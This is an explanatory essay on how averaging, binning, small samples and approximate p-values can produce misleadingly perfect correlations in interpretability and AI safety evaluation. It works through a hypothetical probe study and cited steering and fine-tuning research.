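# Misleadingly Perfect Correlations in Interpretability and AI Safety Evaluation

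## How model measurements become points on a scatter plot

A correlation coefficient is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. Researchers report these coefficients in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, and in safety evaluation, which tests AI models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Some published values are very close to 1. Such a value can reflect a nearly exact relationship, or it can be an aggregation artifact, a correlation that is strong mainly because of how the researchers averaged, binned or grouped their measurements. Binning means sorting measurements into intervals of one variable and plotting one average per interval. To tell the two apart, a reader has to know what the researchers measured and how they processed the data before plotting it.

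### Activations, layers, probes and steering

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The computation passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to what the earlier layers produced. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has 32 layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the hidden state at a given layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers up to that point have added. Each token therefore has one hidden state per layer, which is a vector with several thousand entries.

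Anyone who measures "the activations" has already picked a layer. Sadeghi and Becker used a layer a little under halfway through each model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) mostly used one about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe as a classifier trained to predict a concept from another model's hidden representation. In the simplest case, the probe is a direction w, and its score for a hidden state h is the product w·h, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. To build a probe for truthfulness, for instance, a researcher can record hidden states for true and for false answers, average each set, and use the difference between the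 averages as w. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector to its hidden state while it is running and watches whether its behaviour changes. In Sadeghi and Becker's version, the hidden state h becomes h + a‖h‖w, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a is the steering strength. They compared the directions that best detect truthfulness and sentiment with the directions that best steer them, at ten depths in three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference of averages than the best probe was. A probe score that closely tracks a behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what steering along the same direction would do.

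### From 100,000 tokens to five points

In a hypothetical study, a team wants to know whether the scores from an uncertainty probe correlate with cautious wording. The team writes 200 questions in each of five subjects: arithmetic, geography, history, medicine and law. A model answers each question once, in exactly 100 tokens. The probe scores each token, and a grader rates how heavily each whole response hedges, from 0 to 100.

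The team then averages the 100 token scores in each response, so that every response has one probe score and one rating. Next, it averages the probe scores and ratings across the 200 responses in each subject. This leaves five pairs of numbers, one for each subject, which the team plots as points on the scatter plot.

| Level | Probe scores | Hedging ratings | Possible "n" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 100,000 | 1,000, each copied to 100 tokens | 100,000 |
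| Response | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subject | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An item is the smallest thing measured in a study. Here, single tokens have probe scores but only whole responses have ratings, so the item is the response when correlating the two. A condition is a set of items that the researchers treat alike. Each subject is a condition in this study, while in a steering experiment a condition might be all the runs at one strength. The unit of analysis is what each plotted point represents. The unit in the team's plot is the subject, so n is 5, even though 100,000 probe scores went into the plot.

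Nested data like this are common in the field. The essay *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, by a psychologist working in interpretability, gives examples of nesting such as several measurements from one response, several responses to one prompt and several prompts from one task category. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over each story's tokens, starting from the fiftieth, and then over the stories for each word. What each point represents can also change within a study. One of their correlations uses 64 points, each representing an activity the model might be asked to do, while another uses 35, each representing an emotion vector.

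Biologists have argued about the same question for decades. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) ask whether N in an experiment on eyesight is the number of rats, eyes, cells or mitochondria. They distinguish the entity the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about, the entity the researcher randomly assigns to a treatment, and the entity the researcher measures. N is the number of entities assigned, and measuring each one more often does not increase it. They add that an experiment must also include several of the entities the conclusion is about. To test whether outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice, for example, a researcher must test several strains of each kind. Testing many mice from one strain of each is not enough, because the two strains may differ for reasons unrelated to inbreeding.

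The point about strains also applies to the invented study, even though it has no random assignment. If the team wants to draw conclusions about subjects in general, its sample size is five. Another thousand arithmetic questions would make the arithmetic average more precise but would not add a sixth subject. Law also differs from arithmetic in many ways besides how uncertain the model is.

### Pearson and Spearman correlations

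The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely points follow a straight line. For n pairs of values xᵢ and yᵢ with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where Σ means "add up over all the pairs". A product in the numerator is positive when both values lie on the same side of their means and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The denominator removes the units, so multiplying all the ratings by ten would leave r unchanged. The team's five points give the following.

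| Subject | Mean probe score, x | Mean rating, y | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 22 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| Geography | 2 | 23 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| History | 3 | 25 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Medicine | 4 | 28 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Law | 5 | 32 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The products add up to 25. The squared deviations add up to 10 for x and 66 for y, so r = 25/√660, or about 0.97.

The Spearman correlation, ρ (rho), is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When there are no ties it simplifies to

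ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pair i. The subjects stand in the same order on both measures, so every dᵢ is zero and ρ is exactly 1. If medicine and law traded ratings, two of the differences would be 1 and −1, and ρ would be 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With five untied points no value between 0.9 and 1 is possible.

ρ depends only on the order of the values, not the distances between them. If the law responses had averaged 90 instead of 32, ρ would still be 1, but r would drop to 0.76. Neither coefficient fully describes the shape of the data. A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, mentions Anscombe's quartet, a set of four very different datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation.

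### R squared, p-values and confidence intervals

The square of r, written R², is the share of the variance in one measure explained by a straight-line fit to the other. Here R² is 0.95, so the line explains 95% of the variance among the five subject averages, which differs from the variance among the 1,000 ratings.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two measures were unrelated. *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a page in the documentation for the Python library SciPy, gives an example in which two substances measured in seven human livers have a Spearman correlation of 0.70. A test for a correlation in either direction gives p = 0.08, and a test for only a positive correlation gives p = 0.04. Both figures come from an approximation that is accurate only for large samples. Going through every possible pairing of the seven values instead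 raises the second figure to 0.046. According to the page, a small p-value is not evidence of a large effect. For the team's r of 0.97, the usual test gives p of about 0.005, assuming the five points are independent and both measures are normally distributed. With so few points, an exact count of the possible orderings is safer.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. The standard method for a correlation transforms r to a scale on which its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3). With 50 points and r = 0.7, the interval runs from 0.52 to 0.82. With the team's five points and r = 0.97, it runs from 0.64 to 0.998, and even that is rough because the approximation works better for larger samples.

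The p-value and the interval both depend on n, so a wrong count makes both wrong. If the team entered n = 1,000 because 1,000 responses went into the averages, the interval would shrink to between 0.970 and 0.976, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

### Three correlations from one set of data

The 0.97 is a group-level correlation, one computed over the averages of groups, bins or conditions. The team could also compute the item-level correlation by pooling the subjects and correlating all 1,000 unaveraged pairs. Sociologists have a similar, older term, "individual" correlation, which Robinson used in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) for a correlation that describes something indivisible, such as a person.

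The item-level correlation depends on how much the responses vary within each subject, which the plot of five points does not show. Suppose that within every subject the probe scores have a standard deviation of 2, the ratings have one of 20, and the two are uncorrelated. The differences between subjects contribute a covariance of 25/5 = 5. The total variances are 10/5 + 4 = 6 for the probe scores and 66/5 + 400 = 413.2 for the ratings. The item-level correlation is then 5/√(6 × 413.2), or 0.10, so the probe accounts for about 1% of the variance in the ratings.

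The gap between 0.10 and 0.97 exists because averaging removes most of the variation among responses to the same kind of question. *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* gives a milder example, also invented, in which researchers assign larger or smaller lunches to 40 schools of 100 pupils each and then compare exam results. The correlation between lunch size and exam results might be 0.05 across the 4,000 pupils and 0.20 across the 40 school averages, even though the effect of the lunches is the same.

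The within-group correlation is the correlation among items after the differences between groups are removed. The team calculates it by subtracting each subject's average scores from the scores of its responses and correlating the remainders. In the invented study this correlation is 0 by construction, so among medical questions, for example, a response with a high probe score is no more likely to hedge than one with a low score.

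Averaging can also weaken a correlation. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe a method for estimating the within-person correlation when each person supplies several measurements. It fits one line per person, with a common slope and separate heights. In their made-up data for ten participants with five measurements each, the within-person correlation is 0.96, but the correlation falls to 0.13 when they average each participant's measurements into a single point. Real data can show a similar difference. *End-tidal CO2 responses and ventilatory correlates during voluntary hyperventilation*, a 2026 study of 30 people and 2,298 observations, found that the carbon dioxide level at the end of a breath fell over time within participants (r = −0.64), while the correlation between participants was 0.01.

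The team with the uncertainty probe can calculate all three coefficients from the same responses, and it may want to make any of three claims. The first is that subjects with higher average probe scores draw more heavily hedged responses on average. The second is that the probe can work as a monitor, picking out single responses in which the model is hedging. The third is that the direction behind the probe causes the hedging, which would take a steering experiment to test. Which of these claims does a correlation of 0.97 among five points support?

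## Perfect rank correlations among a handful of points

The team's five subjects ranked in the same order on both measures, so their Spearman correlation was exactly 1. Before choosing among the three claims, the team should find out how often five points produce a perfect rank correlation when the two measures are unrelated.

### Counting the orderings

Suppose the team lists the five subjects in order of probe score. If the hedging ratings are unrelated to the scores and no two ratings tie, every order of the ratings is equally likely. Any of the five can come first, any of the other four second, and so on, so there are 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Only one matches the order of the probe scores, giving ρ = 1, and only one reverses it, giving ρ = −1.

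So with n points, the chance of ρ = 1 is 1/n!, and the chance of a perfect ordering in either direction is 2/n!. The second figure is also the two-sided p-value of a perfect correlation, because no result is more extreme.

| Points | Possible orders | Two-sided p for a perfect ordering | Next-highest ρ | Two-sided p for that ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.333 |
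| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.94 | 0.017 |

With three or four points, no rank correlation can be significant at the customary 0.05 level, and with five, only a perfect one can. If researchers published five-point rank correlations only when they were significant, every published one would be exactly 1 or −1, however weak the underlying relationships were.

The same counting works for Pearson correlations, but each dataset needs its own list of 120 values. *Multiple testing* (2026) does this for five car models. Doubling the smaller tail of the list gives p = 28/120, or 0.233, and counting every value at least as far from zero as the observed one gives 29/120, or 0.242. The standard test, which assumes normal data, gives 0.241. The methods agree well for an unremarkable correlation like this one, but they differ at the extremes because a p-value computed from a finite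 list has a minimum above zero. In *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), which tests classifiers by retraining them on shuffled labels, that minimum is 1/M for M possible shuffles.

### Fisher's interval with five points

A p-value of 0.017 suggests that some relationship exists and leaves its strength open. For Pearson correlations, the transformation behind the standard confidence interval is due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

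z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

With five points, the standard error, 1/√(n − 3), is 0.71. For r = 0.99, z is 2.65. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 1.26 to 4.03, which converts back to a range for r of about 0.85 to 0.999.

For r = 0.8, the same steps give an interval of −0.28 to 0.99, so five points with a correlation of 0.8 are compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one. With intervals this wide, it is unsurprising that some correlations among small sets of AI models have vanished as researchers added more models.

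With four points, the confidence interval for r = 0.99 widens to between 0.60 and 0.9998, and with three, the formula divides by zero. The statistical language R reports the interval only for four or more pairs, according to the R Project's *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples*.

Fisher's formula also assumes that the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with five points. The seven human livers in SciPy's example show what can go wrong. Their Spearman correlation was 0.70, but SciPy's *Pearson’s Correlation* gives r = 0.93 for the same data. The second substance hardly changes among the four livers with the least collagen and rises only in the other three, which produce most of the correlation. Fisher's interval, 0.61 to 0.99, does not account for this. The assumption fits steering experiments even less well, since the researcher picks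 the steering strengths and can usually raise r by spreading them further apart.

### When software reports p = 0

Most researchers get their p-values from a function call. The usual method for Spearman correlations calculates

t = ρ√[(n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)]

and looks up the result in Student's t distribution. When ρ = 1, the denominator is zero, t is infinite and p is 0. This happens with 3,000 points and it happens with three, where the true figure is one in three. Sometimes rounding inside the computer leaves ρ at 0.9999999999999999. The printed p-value for five points is then about 10⁻²⁴, which is just as wrong and looks less like an error.

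SciPy's `spearmanr` function uses this approximation, and its documentation says the p-value is accurate only for samples of more than 500 observations. In a documented example with six points, the approximate p-value is 0.072 and the exact one is 0.103. A newer function, `spearmanrho`, can calculate exact p-values, but not by default. For five points with a correlation of 0.82, SciPy lists a default p-value of 0.089 and an exact one of 0.133. The error can change a conclusion, since at ρ = 0.9 with five points the approximation gives 0.037, which most readers would call significant, while the exact value is 0.083.

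The figure of 500 is cautious for everyday use. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, simulated 10,000 datasets of ten unrelated, normally distributed pairs. At the 5% level, the t approximation gave false positives in 4.98% of them. The approximation is misleading when there are fewer than ten points and the correlation is perfect or nearly perfect.

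R handles five points correctly because its "exact" option is exact below ten points. For ten or more, the option uses an approximation. Simcha and Savicky (2009) discussed the consequences on a mailing list for R's developers, in *cor.test(method = spearman, exact = TRUE) not exact (PR#14095)*. Simcha had entered ten perfectly ordered points and got a one-sided p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The correct value is 1/10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than a billion times larger. Simcha accepted that the calculation was good enough for most purposes but thought it absurd to call it exact. Savicky considered the error small and recommended an add-on package, pspearman, which returned exactly 1/10!. The package includes precomputed distributions for up to 22 points, according to R Documentation's *Spearman's rank correlation test with precomputed null distribution*.

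Both of Simcha's numbers lead to the same conclusion for a single test, but they would lead to different conclusions for someone scanning ten million directions in a model's activations. With ten data points, that person should expect about three directions to show a perfect positive rank correlation by chance.

A permutation test avoids the approximation. It holds one measure fixed, pairs it with every possible order of the other, calculates ρ each time and counts how many values are at least as extreme as the observed one. In Python, the team's data need only a few lines:

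```python
from scipy import stats

probe = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
rating = [22, 23, 25, 28, 32]

stats.spearmanr(probe, rating).pvalue    # 0, or about 1e-24

def rho(order):
    return stats.spearmanr(order, rating).statistic

stats.permutation_test((probe,), rho,
                       permutation_type="pairings").pvalue    # 0.0167
```

The answer is 2/120, as in the table. With seven or fewer points, the function goes through every order. Eight points have 40,320 orders, more than the default limit of 9,999, so the function draws random shuffles unless the user raises the limit.

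Shuffling tests whether two measures are independent, which is a stricter condition than having no correlation. Yu and Hutson simulated data in which half the pairs came from a population with a correlation of 0.9 and half from one with −0.9. The overall correlation was zero, but the measures were not independent. With ordinary shuffling at the 5% level, 9.2% of samples of ten and 9.5% of samples of 200 showed a significant positive correlation. Yu and Hutson reduced these rates to 5.7% and 4.9% by dividing ρ by an estimate of its variability before shuffling.

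That remedy does not help with five points. A perfect ordering scores 0.77 on the adjusted scale. If the lowest two points swap ranks and the highest two do the same, ρ falls to 0.8 but the adjusted score rises to 0.89.

### Searching thirty layers

The exact value of 0.017 applies to a correlation that the team calculated once. Interpretability researchers often have many to choose from, because they can build the same probe at every layer. Suppose that a model has 30 layers, that none of the 30 probes has anything to do with hedging, and that the results at different layers are independent. The chance that a given layer does not produce ρ = 1 with five subjects is 119/120. The chance that at least one of the 30 does is

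1 − (119/120)³⁰ = 0.22.

If the team would also have accepted ρ = −1, perhaps by saying that the probe measures confidence, the chance rises to 1 − (59/60)³⁰, or 0.40.

| Points | At least one ρ = 1 in 30 layers | At least one perfect ordering in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 93% |
| 5 | 22% | 40% |
| 6 | 4% | 8% |

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 30 layers, a perfect ordering of five points has a corrected p-value of 30 × 1/60 = 0.5, and a perfect ordering of six has 0.083. The team would need seven subjects in perfect order to get below 0.05.

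Real layers are not independent. The hidden states at layers 14 and 15, for example, are usually similar. The expected number of perfect orderings by chance is still 30/60, or one half, but they tend to occur in neighbouring layers. The chance of finding at least one is therefore lower than 40%, but a team that finds one is likely to find several in a row. A run of four neighbouring layers with ρ = 1 may therefore be little more than a single coincidence, even if it looks like four separate confirmations.

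*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks for language models, tests its Spearman correlations by permutation because the standard approximations work poorly on small datasets. In the main text, it calls a correlation significant only if the p-value stays below 0.05 after adjustment for the number of tests. Such an adjustment works only if it covers every layer, probe and grouping that researchers tried. Picking the best layer and then testing it on the same data is a form of circular analysis, and an exact p-value does not correct for it.

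### Conditions that come in order

The argument so far depends on every order of the ratings being equally likely. This is plausible for arithmetic, geography, history, medicine and law, which have no natural sequence. But steering strengths, layers and training checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) do have one, and measurements along a sequence tend to change gradually.

If a model's arithmetic score and average answer length both rise at each of five successive checkpoints, their rank correlation is perfect (ρ = 1). The same is true of any two series that rise at every checkpoint, such as the arithmetic score and the training run's cumulative electricity bill. The exact p-value of 0.017 justifies rejecting the hypothesis that the values fell in random order. That hypothesis was already implausible for a model in training, so rejecting it is not evidence that arithmetic score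 and answer length are related.

Statisticians study this problem with random walks, series in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step. Over a short stretch, a random walk is surprisingly likely to rise or fall at every step. Five points have four steps between them, and if each step is equally likely to go up or down, all four go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. If the five values were shuffled at random instead, the probability of a perfect ordering would be one in sixty. Across 30 independent five-point walks, the chance of at least one perfect ordering is 98%.

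More data do not solve the problem. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 5,000 pairs of independent walks with 2,000 points each. In 37% of the pairs, the Spearman correlation (ρ) was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and about 95% of the pairs were significant in a standard test at the 5% level. Xie and Zhu had to raise the threshold for ρ from 0.044 to 0.81 to bring the false positive rate down to 5%. They also proved that exact rank tests and unrestricted shuffling fail in the same way, with a false positive rate that approaches 100% as the walks get longer. Shuffling destroys the continuity of a walk, so it compares a smooth series with jagged ones that the process would almost never produce.

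The raised threshold can make the test miss real dependence. Xie and Zhu constructed pairs of walks in which the steps of one completely determine the steps of the other, and when the walks are long, the corrected test detects only about 5% of these pairs.

One remedy is to correlate the changes between consecutive points instead of the values themselves. In the simulations, the correlations between the steps of independent random walks shrank towards zero, as they should. But five checkpoints give only four changes, and even a perfect rank correlation across four points has p = 0.083.

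Steering strengths raise a different difficulty, because each strength is a separate run and nothing accumulates from one to the next. Let f be some smooth measure of the model's behaviour, such as the probability of an apologetic answer, and let v be the steering vector and a its strength. For small strengths,

f(h + av) ≈ f(h) + a(∇f·v)

where ∇f·v is the rate at which f changes as the hidden state h moves along v. Unless this rate is zero, the behaviour rises or falls steadily with a. A precise enough experiment will therefore find ρ = 1 or ρ = −1 for nearly any vector, including a random one. Only the sign and the size of the effect can set a meaningful vector apart, and for a random vector the sign is a coin toss.

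Random vectors are thus a better comparison than shuffled data. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses ten of them in its experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. It plots the sycophancy rate at each steering strength for vectors derived from critical personas, next to a band for the random vectors. In Google's Gemma model, the critical-persona curve is outside the band by a strength of 1,000 and furthest from it at 2,000. With only ten random vectors, the p-value in a formal test can't be lower than 1/11 even if the chosen vector beats them all, and reaching 0.05 would take nineteen.

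### Dose-response curves

A perfect ordering can still be good evidence if researchers predicted it beforehand and their measurements are precise enough to establish the order. Suppose they predict that a behaviour will increase with every rise in steering strength, and it does. They have not chosen the layer or the direction of the correlation after seeing the results. They also set the strengths themselves, so no third factor, such as the amount of training, could have driven both measures.

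The second condition is easy to overlook because ρ doesn't measure how precise each point is. Suppose the average hedging ratings of 22, 23, 25, 28 and 32 came from five steering strengths instead of five subjects, with 200 responses at each strength and a standard deviation of 20 within each set. Each average has a standard error of 1.4, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2, so the gap between 22 and 23 is only half a standard error. Even if these were the true averages, a repeat of the experiment would put them in the same order only about half the time. With 5,000 responses per strength, it would do so about 99% of the time, but ρ is 1 in both cases.

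A dose-response curve, which plots the average response at each strength with its error, shows the difference. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) reports curves of this kind for emotions such as gratitude, injected into models that were simulating people, and compares each dose with a written prompt meant to induce the same emotion. Gratitude rose steadily with the dose. The lowest dose fell far short of the prompt (t = −8.48) and the highest clearly exceeded it (t = 10.20), so the order of those two doses is hardly in doubt. At the highest dose, though, only 72% of the responses were still in a usable format, and the last point on the curve is an average over those responses alone.

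Breakdowns at high doses can also make ρ depend on the highest dose the researcher tests. If the responses to four increasing doses are 1, 2, 3 and 4, ρ is 1. If the model's output breaks down at a fifth, higher dose and the response drops to 0, ρ for all five doses is 0.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes several such shapes in one model. Steering for autonomy worked increasingly well as its strength rose, then its effect dropped sharply. Steering for eagerness to use tools made performance worse at middle strengths and produced a new, stable behaviour at high strengths. Steering for persistence steadily suppressed the model's habit of asking the user questions. This last result would have a rank correlation close to −1, the strongest of the three, even though the steering did not redirect the model to another behaviour.

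*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) varied the activation of a single neuron and had three AI raters judge how distant the replies sounded. Distance generally increased with the dose, but with small reversals, so ρ would be below 1. Varying a randomly chosen neuron had little effect until the output collapsed at one extreme. This contrast between the two neurons is better evidence than a perfect ordering without a control would be, although one random neuron shows little about how much random neurons vary.

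Averaging over repeated runs can also hide failures. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) counts a dose-response curve as a success if ρ is at least 0.95 across ten doses, and calculates ρ separately for each of eight random seeds. On a humanities task, one method of selecting where to intervene passed on three seeds and another passed on five. The second method's average ρ was 0.94, which could be mistaken for success on nearly every seed. If the curves had been averaged over the seeds first, the resulting curve might have been perfectly ordered for both methods.

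A slope with its standard error shows how much the behaviour changes per unit of steering, which ρ does not. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) estimates such slopes for the effect of steering one behaviour on each of 67 behaviours, using about 128,000 generated responses per model. The researchers found only minor curvature when they checked the straight-line fits, and they re-estimated the slopes from two separate halves of the prompts to see whether the estimates agreed.

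Precision and prediction don't establish what the behaviour is responding to, because raising a dose usually raises something else too. Sofroniew and colleagues told a model about increasing doses of the painkiller Tylenol and tracked how their emotion vectors responded. *From Stories to Features* (2026) repeats the experiment with three smaller models and two more medicines. To control for rising numbers, it also includes prompts about a walk of 1,000 to 9,000 steps. The plotted vectors rose with the drug doses but stayed nearly flat as the number of steps increased.

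The control is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers chose which vectors to plot. For each model, they took the two vectors, out of a library of 1,036, whose average response to the drugs most exceeded their response to the steps. This rule favours vectors that rise with the drugs and stay flat for the steps, so the plot would lean towards that pattern even if the whole library responded at random. The researchers could have avoided this by choosing the vectors on one set of prompts and plotting them on another.

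Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a stronger control in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They fine-tuned four models on mixtures of harmless examples and examples of compliance with harmful requests, using 19 proportions of harmful examples from 0% to 100% and ten training runs for each. They then scored how closely the change in each model's weights resembled the change from purely harmful training. The score's Spearman correlation with the proportion of harmful examples was between 0.986 and 0.992 in the four models. Each correlation is based on 190 trained models, so chance can't explain it.

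Bao and colleagues nevertheless called the association ambiguous by itself. A larger share of harmful examples exposes the model to more harmful requests and trains it to comply with more of them, and either could raise the score. They therefore trained pairs of models on the same requests, in the same order and with the same random seed, changing only whether the answers complied or refused. As the share of harmful requests grew, the score rose in the models trained to comply, but stayed much lower and generally fell in those trained to refuse.

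## How averaging and binning strengthen a correlation

A few points can fall close to a line by chance. Averages can also do so because they contain less noise than the individual items, even when the data are plentiful and the relationship is real. This noise reduction is why the team's correlation rose from 0.10 among single responses to 0.97 among subject averages.

### How noise cancels

Each hedging rating is the sum of two parts, the typical rating for its subject and a deviation peculiar to that response. Let σ² be the variance of the deviations. When the team averages m responses from one subject, the typical rating is present in all of them and comes through unchanged. The deviations are positive for some responses and negative for others, so they partly cancel. If they are independent, their variances add, and their sum has variance mσ². Dividing a sum by m divides its variance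 by m², which leaves the average deviation with variance

mσ²/m² = σ²/m.

In the team's data, the ratings within a subject have a standard deviation of 20, so σ² is 400. Averaging 200 responses reduces this variance to 2 but leaves the variance between subjects at 13.2. Differences between subjects therefore make up 3% of the variance in the single ratings and 87% of the variance in the averages.

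The same thing happens to the probe scores, whose variance is 2 between subjects and 4 within them. The covariance stays at 5, because the deviations in the two measures are unrelated. If the subject averages in the team's table are the true ones, the correlation to expect from m responses per subject is roughly

r = 5/√[(2 + 4/m)(13.2 + 400/m)].

| Responses averaged per subject | Expected r |
|---|---|
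| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0.97 |

The probe is equally good in every row. A team that can afford more questions will report a higher correlation.

Noise cancels this way only if it is independent from item to item. In the school-lunch example, averaging by school raised the correlation with exam results only from 0.05 to 0.20. Lunches explain 0.05², or 0.0025, of the variance among pupils. If the other 0.9975 were independent noise, averaging over 100 pupils per school would shrink it to about 0.01 and raise the correlation to √(0.0025/0.0125), or 0.45. The lower correlation of 0.20 implies that about 5% of the variance in results comes from things a whole school shares, such as its teachers. Averaging over pupils cannot remove that part, so the correlation would not exceed about 0.22 however many pupils each school had.

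The groups also have to differ by more than chance. If the team split its 1,000 responses at random into five groups and averaged each group, the differences between subjects would average out along with the other variation. The correlation would still centre on about 0.10, but with only five points it could easily fall anywhere between −0.86 and 0.90.

### Reliability formulas

Psychologists have had formulas for these effects for more than a century. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that is signal and not noise. In 1904, Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank correlation, showed how noise weakens, or attenuates, a correlation:

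observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the differences between subjects are the signal, the reliability of a single probe score is 2/6, or 0.33, and that of a single rating is 13.2/413.2, or 0.032. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.97 × √(0.33 × 0.032) = 0.10, which matches the correlation found among single responses.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of m measurements from the reliability R of one:

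reliability of the average = mR/[1 + (m − 1)R]

This formula is another form of the σ²/m rule. With signal variance S and noise variance N, the average has reliability S/(S + N/m). Multiplying the numerator and denominator by m and then dividing both by S + N gives the formula. For 200 responses per subject, it gives a reliability of 0.87 for the ratings and 0.99 for the probe scores. Spearman's formula then gives the 0.90 in the table.

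Spearman's formula can be run backwards to estimate what a correlation would be without noise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used it this way to check whether noisy ratings could explain a low correlation. The study gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour, covering five traits such as verbosity and guardedness, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. Across the 25 models, the questionnaire scores and the human ratings had a mean correlation of 0.09.

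To measure how noisy the average ratings were, Contreras split each model's ratings into random halves, correlated the two sets of 25 averages, and applied the Spearman-Brown formula with m = 2, since each half contains only half the ratings. Over 1,000 such splits, the reliability was between 0.31 and 0.62, depending on the trait. Even a perfect questionnaire could therefore not correlate with these ratings at more than 0.55 to 0.78. Dividing the observed correlations by these limits raised verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71 but left the other four traits between −0.18 and 0.26, so noise in the ratings does not explain their weak correlations.

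That 0.71 is much less certain than it looks. The 95% interval around the 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing its ends by the ceiling of 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, which extends above the maximum possible correlation of 1. This range also doesn't account for error in the reliability estimate. More data would be better than a correction, but by the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability from 0.31 to 0.9 would take 20 times as many ratings, or about 740 per model instead of the median of 37.

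The verbosity result also shows that averaging can raise a correlation without making it statistically significant. When Contreras correlated the 25 models' scores and ratings within each of 20 prompts, the mean correlation was 0.22, which was significant in a test across the prompts (p = 0.008). Averaging over the prompts raised the correlation to 0.40, but its interval included zero. The paper describes this as aggregation weakening a real signal, although r nearly doubled. Part of the difference in significance arises because the test treats the 20 prompts as independent samples, even though the same 25 models answered all of them.

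Both formulas depend on a decision about what counts as noise. If two graders give the same response different ratings, the difference is measurement error, and removing it brings the correlation closer to its true value. But if one answer about medicine hedges more than another, the answers really do differ. The calculation for the team's data treated both kinds of variation as noise. That is reasonable for a claim about subjects such as medicine, but not for a claim that the probe can monitor single responses, because it discards the variation that the monitor has to detect.

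### Ten bins from 10,000 items

In binning, the researcher creates the groups by sorting items on one of the two variables being correlated, rather than using groups that already exist, like the team's subjects. This makes the effect on r larger and easier to predict.

Take 10,000 items with a normally distributed x of variance 1, and let

y = 0.1x + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.99. The variance of y is then 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and the item-level correlation is 0.1. Sort the items by x, cut the list into ten bins of 1,000, and plot the average x and average y of each bin.

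When points are sorted by x before binning, the bin averages keep nearly all the variation in x. The averages of x in the ten bins are about ±0.13, ±0.39, ±0.68, ±1.04 and ±1.75, and the mean of their squares is 0.96, so 96% of the variance in x lies between the bins. With random bins of 1,000 points each, that share would be about 0.1%.

The average y of a bin is 0.1 times its average x, plus the average of 1,000 noise terms. The first part varies across bins with variance 0.1² × 0.96 = 0.0096. The second has variance 0.99/1,000 = 0.00099. The correlation among the ten points is therefore about

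r = √[0.0096/(0.0096 + 0.00099)] = 0.95.

With 100,000 items and bins of 10,000, the noise term falls to 0.000099 and r rises to 0.995, even though the item-level correlation is still 0.1.

Binning hardly changes the slope either. A line fitted to the 10,000 items has an expected slope of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.0100, and a line fitted to the ten averages has the same expected slope with a standard error of 0.0102. Both slopes are about ten standard errors from zero, so binning has neither created the relationship nor added to the evidence for it. The plot of ten points accurately shows how the average of y changes with x, and it is much easier to read than a plot of all 10,000 items.

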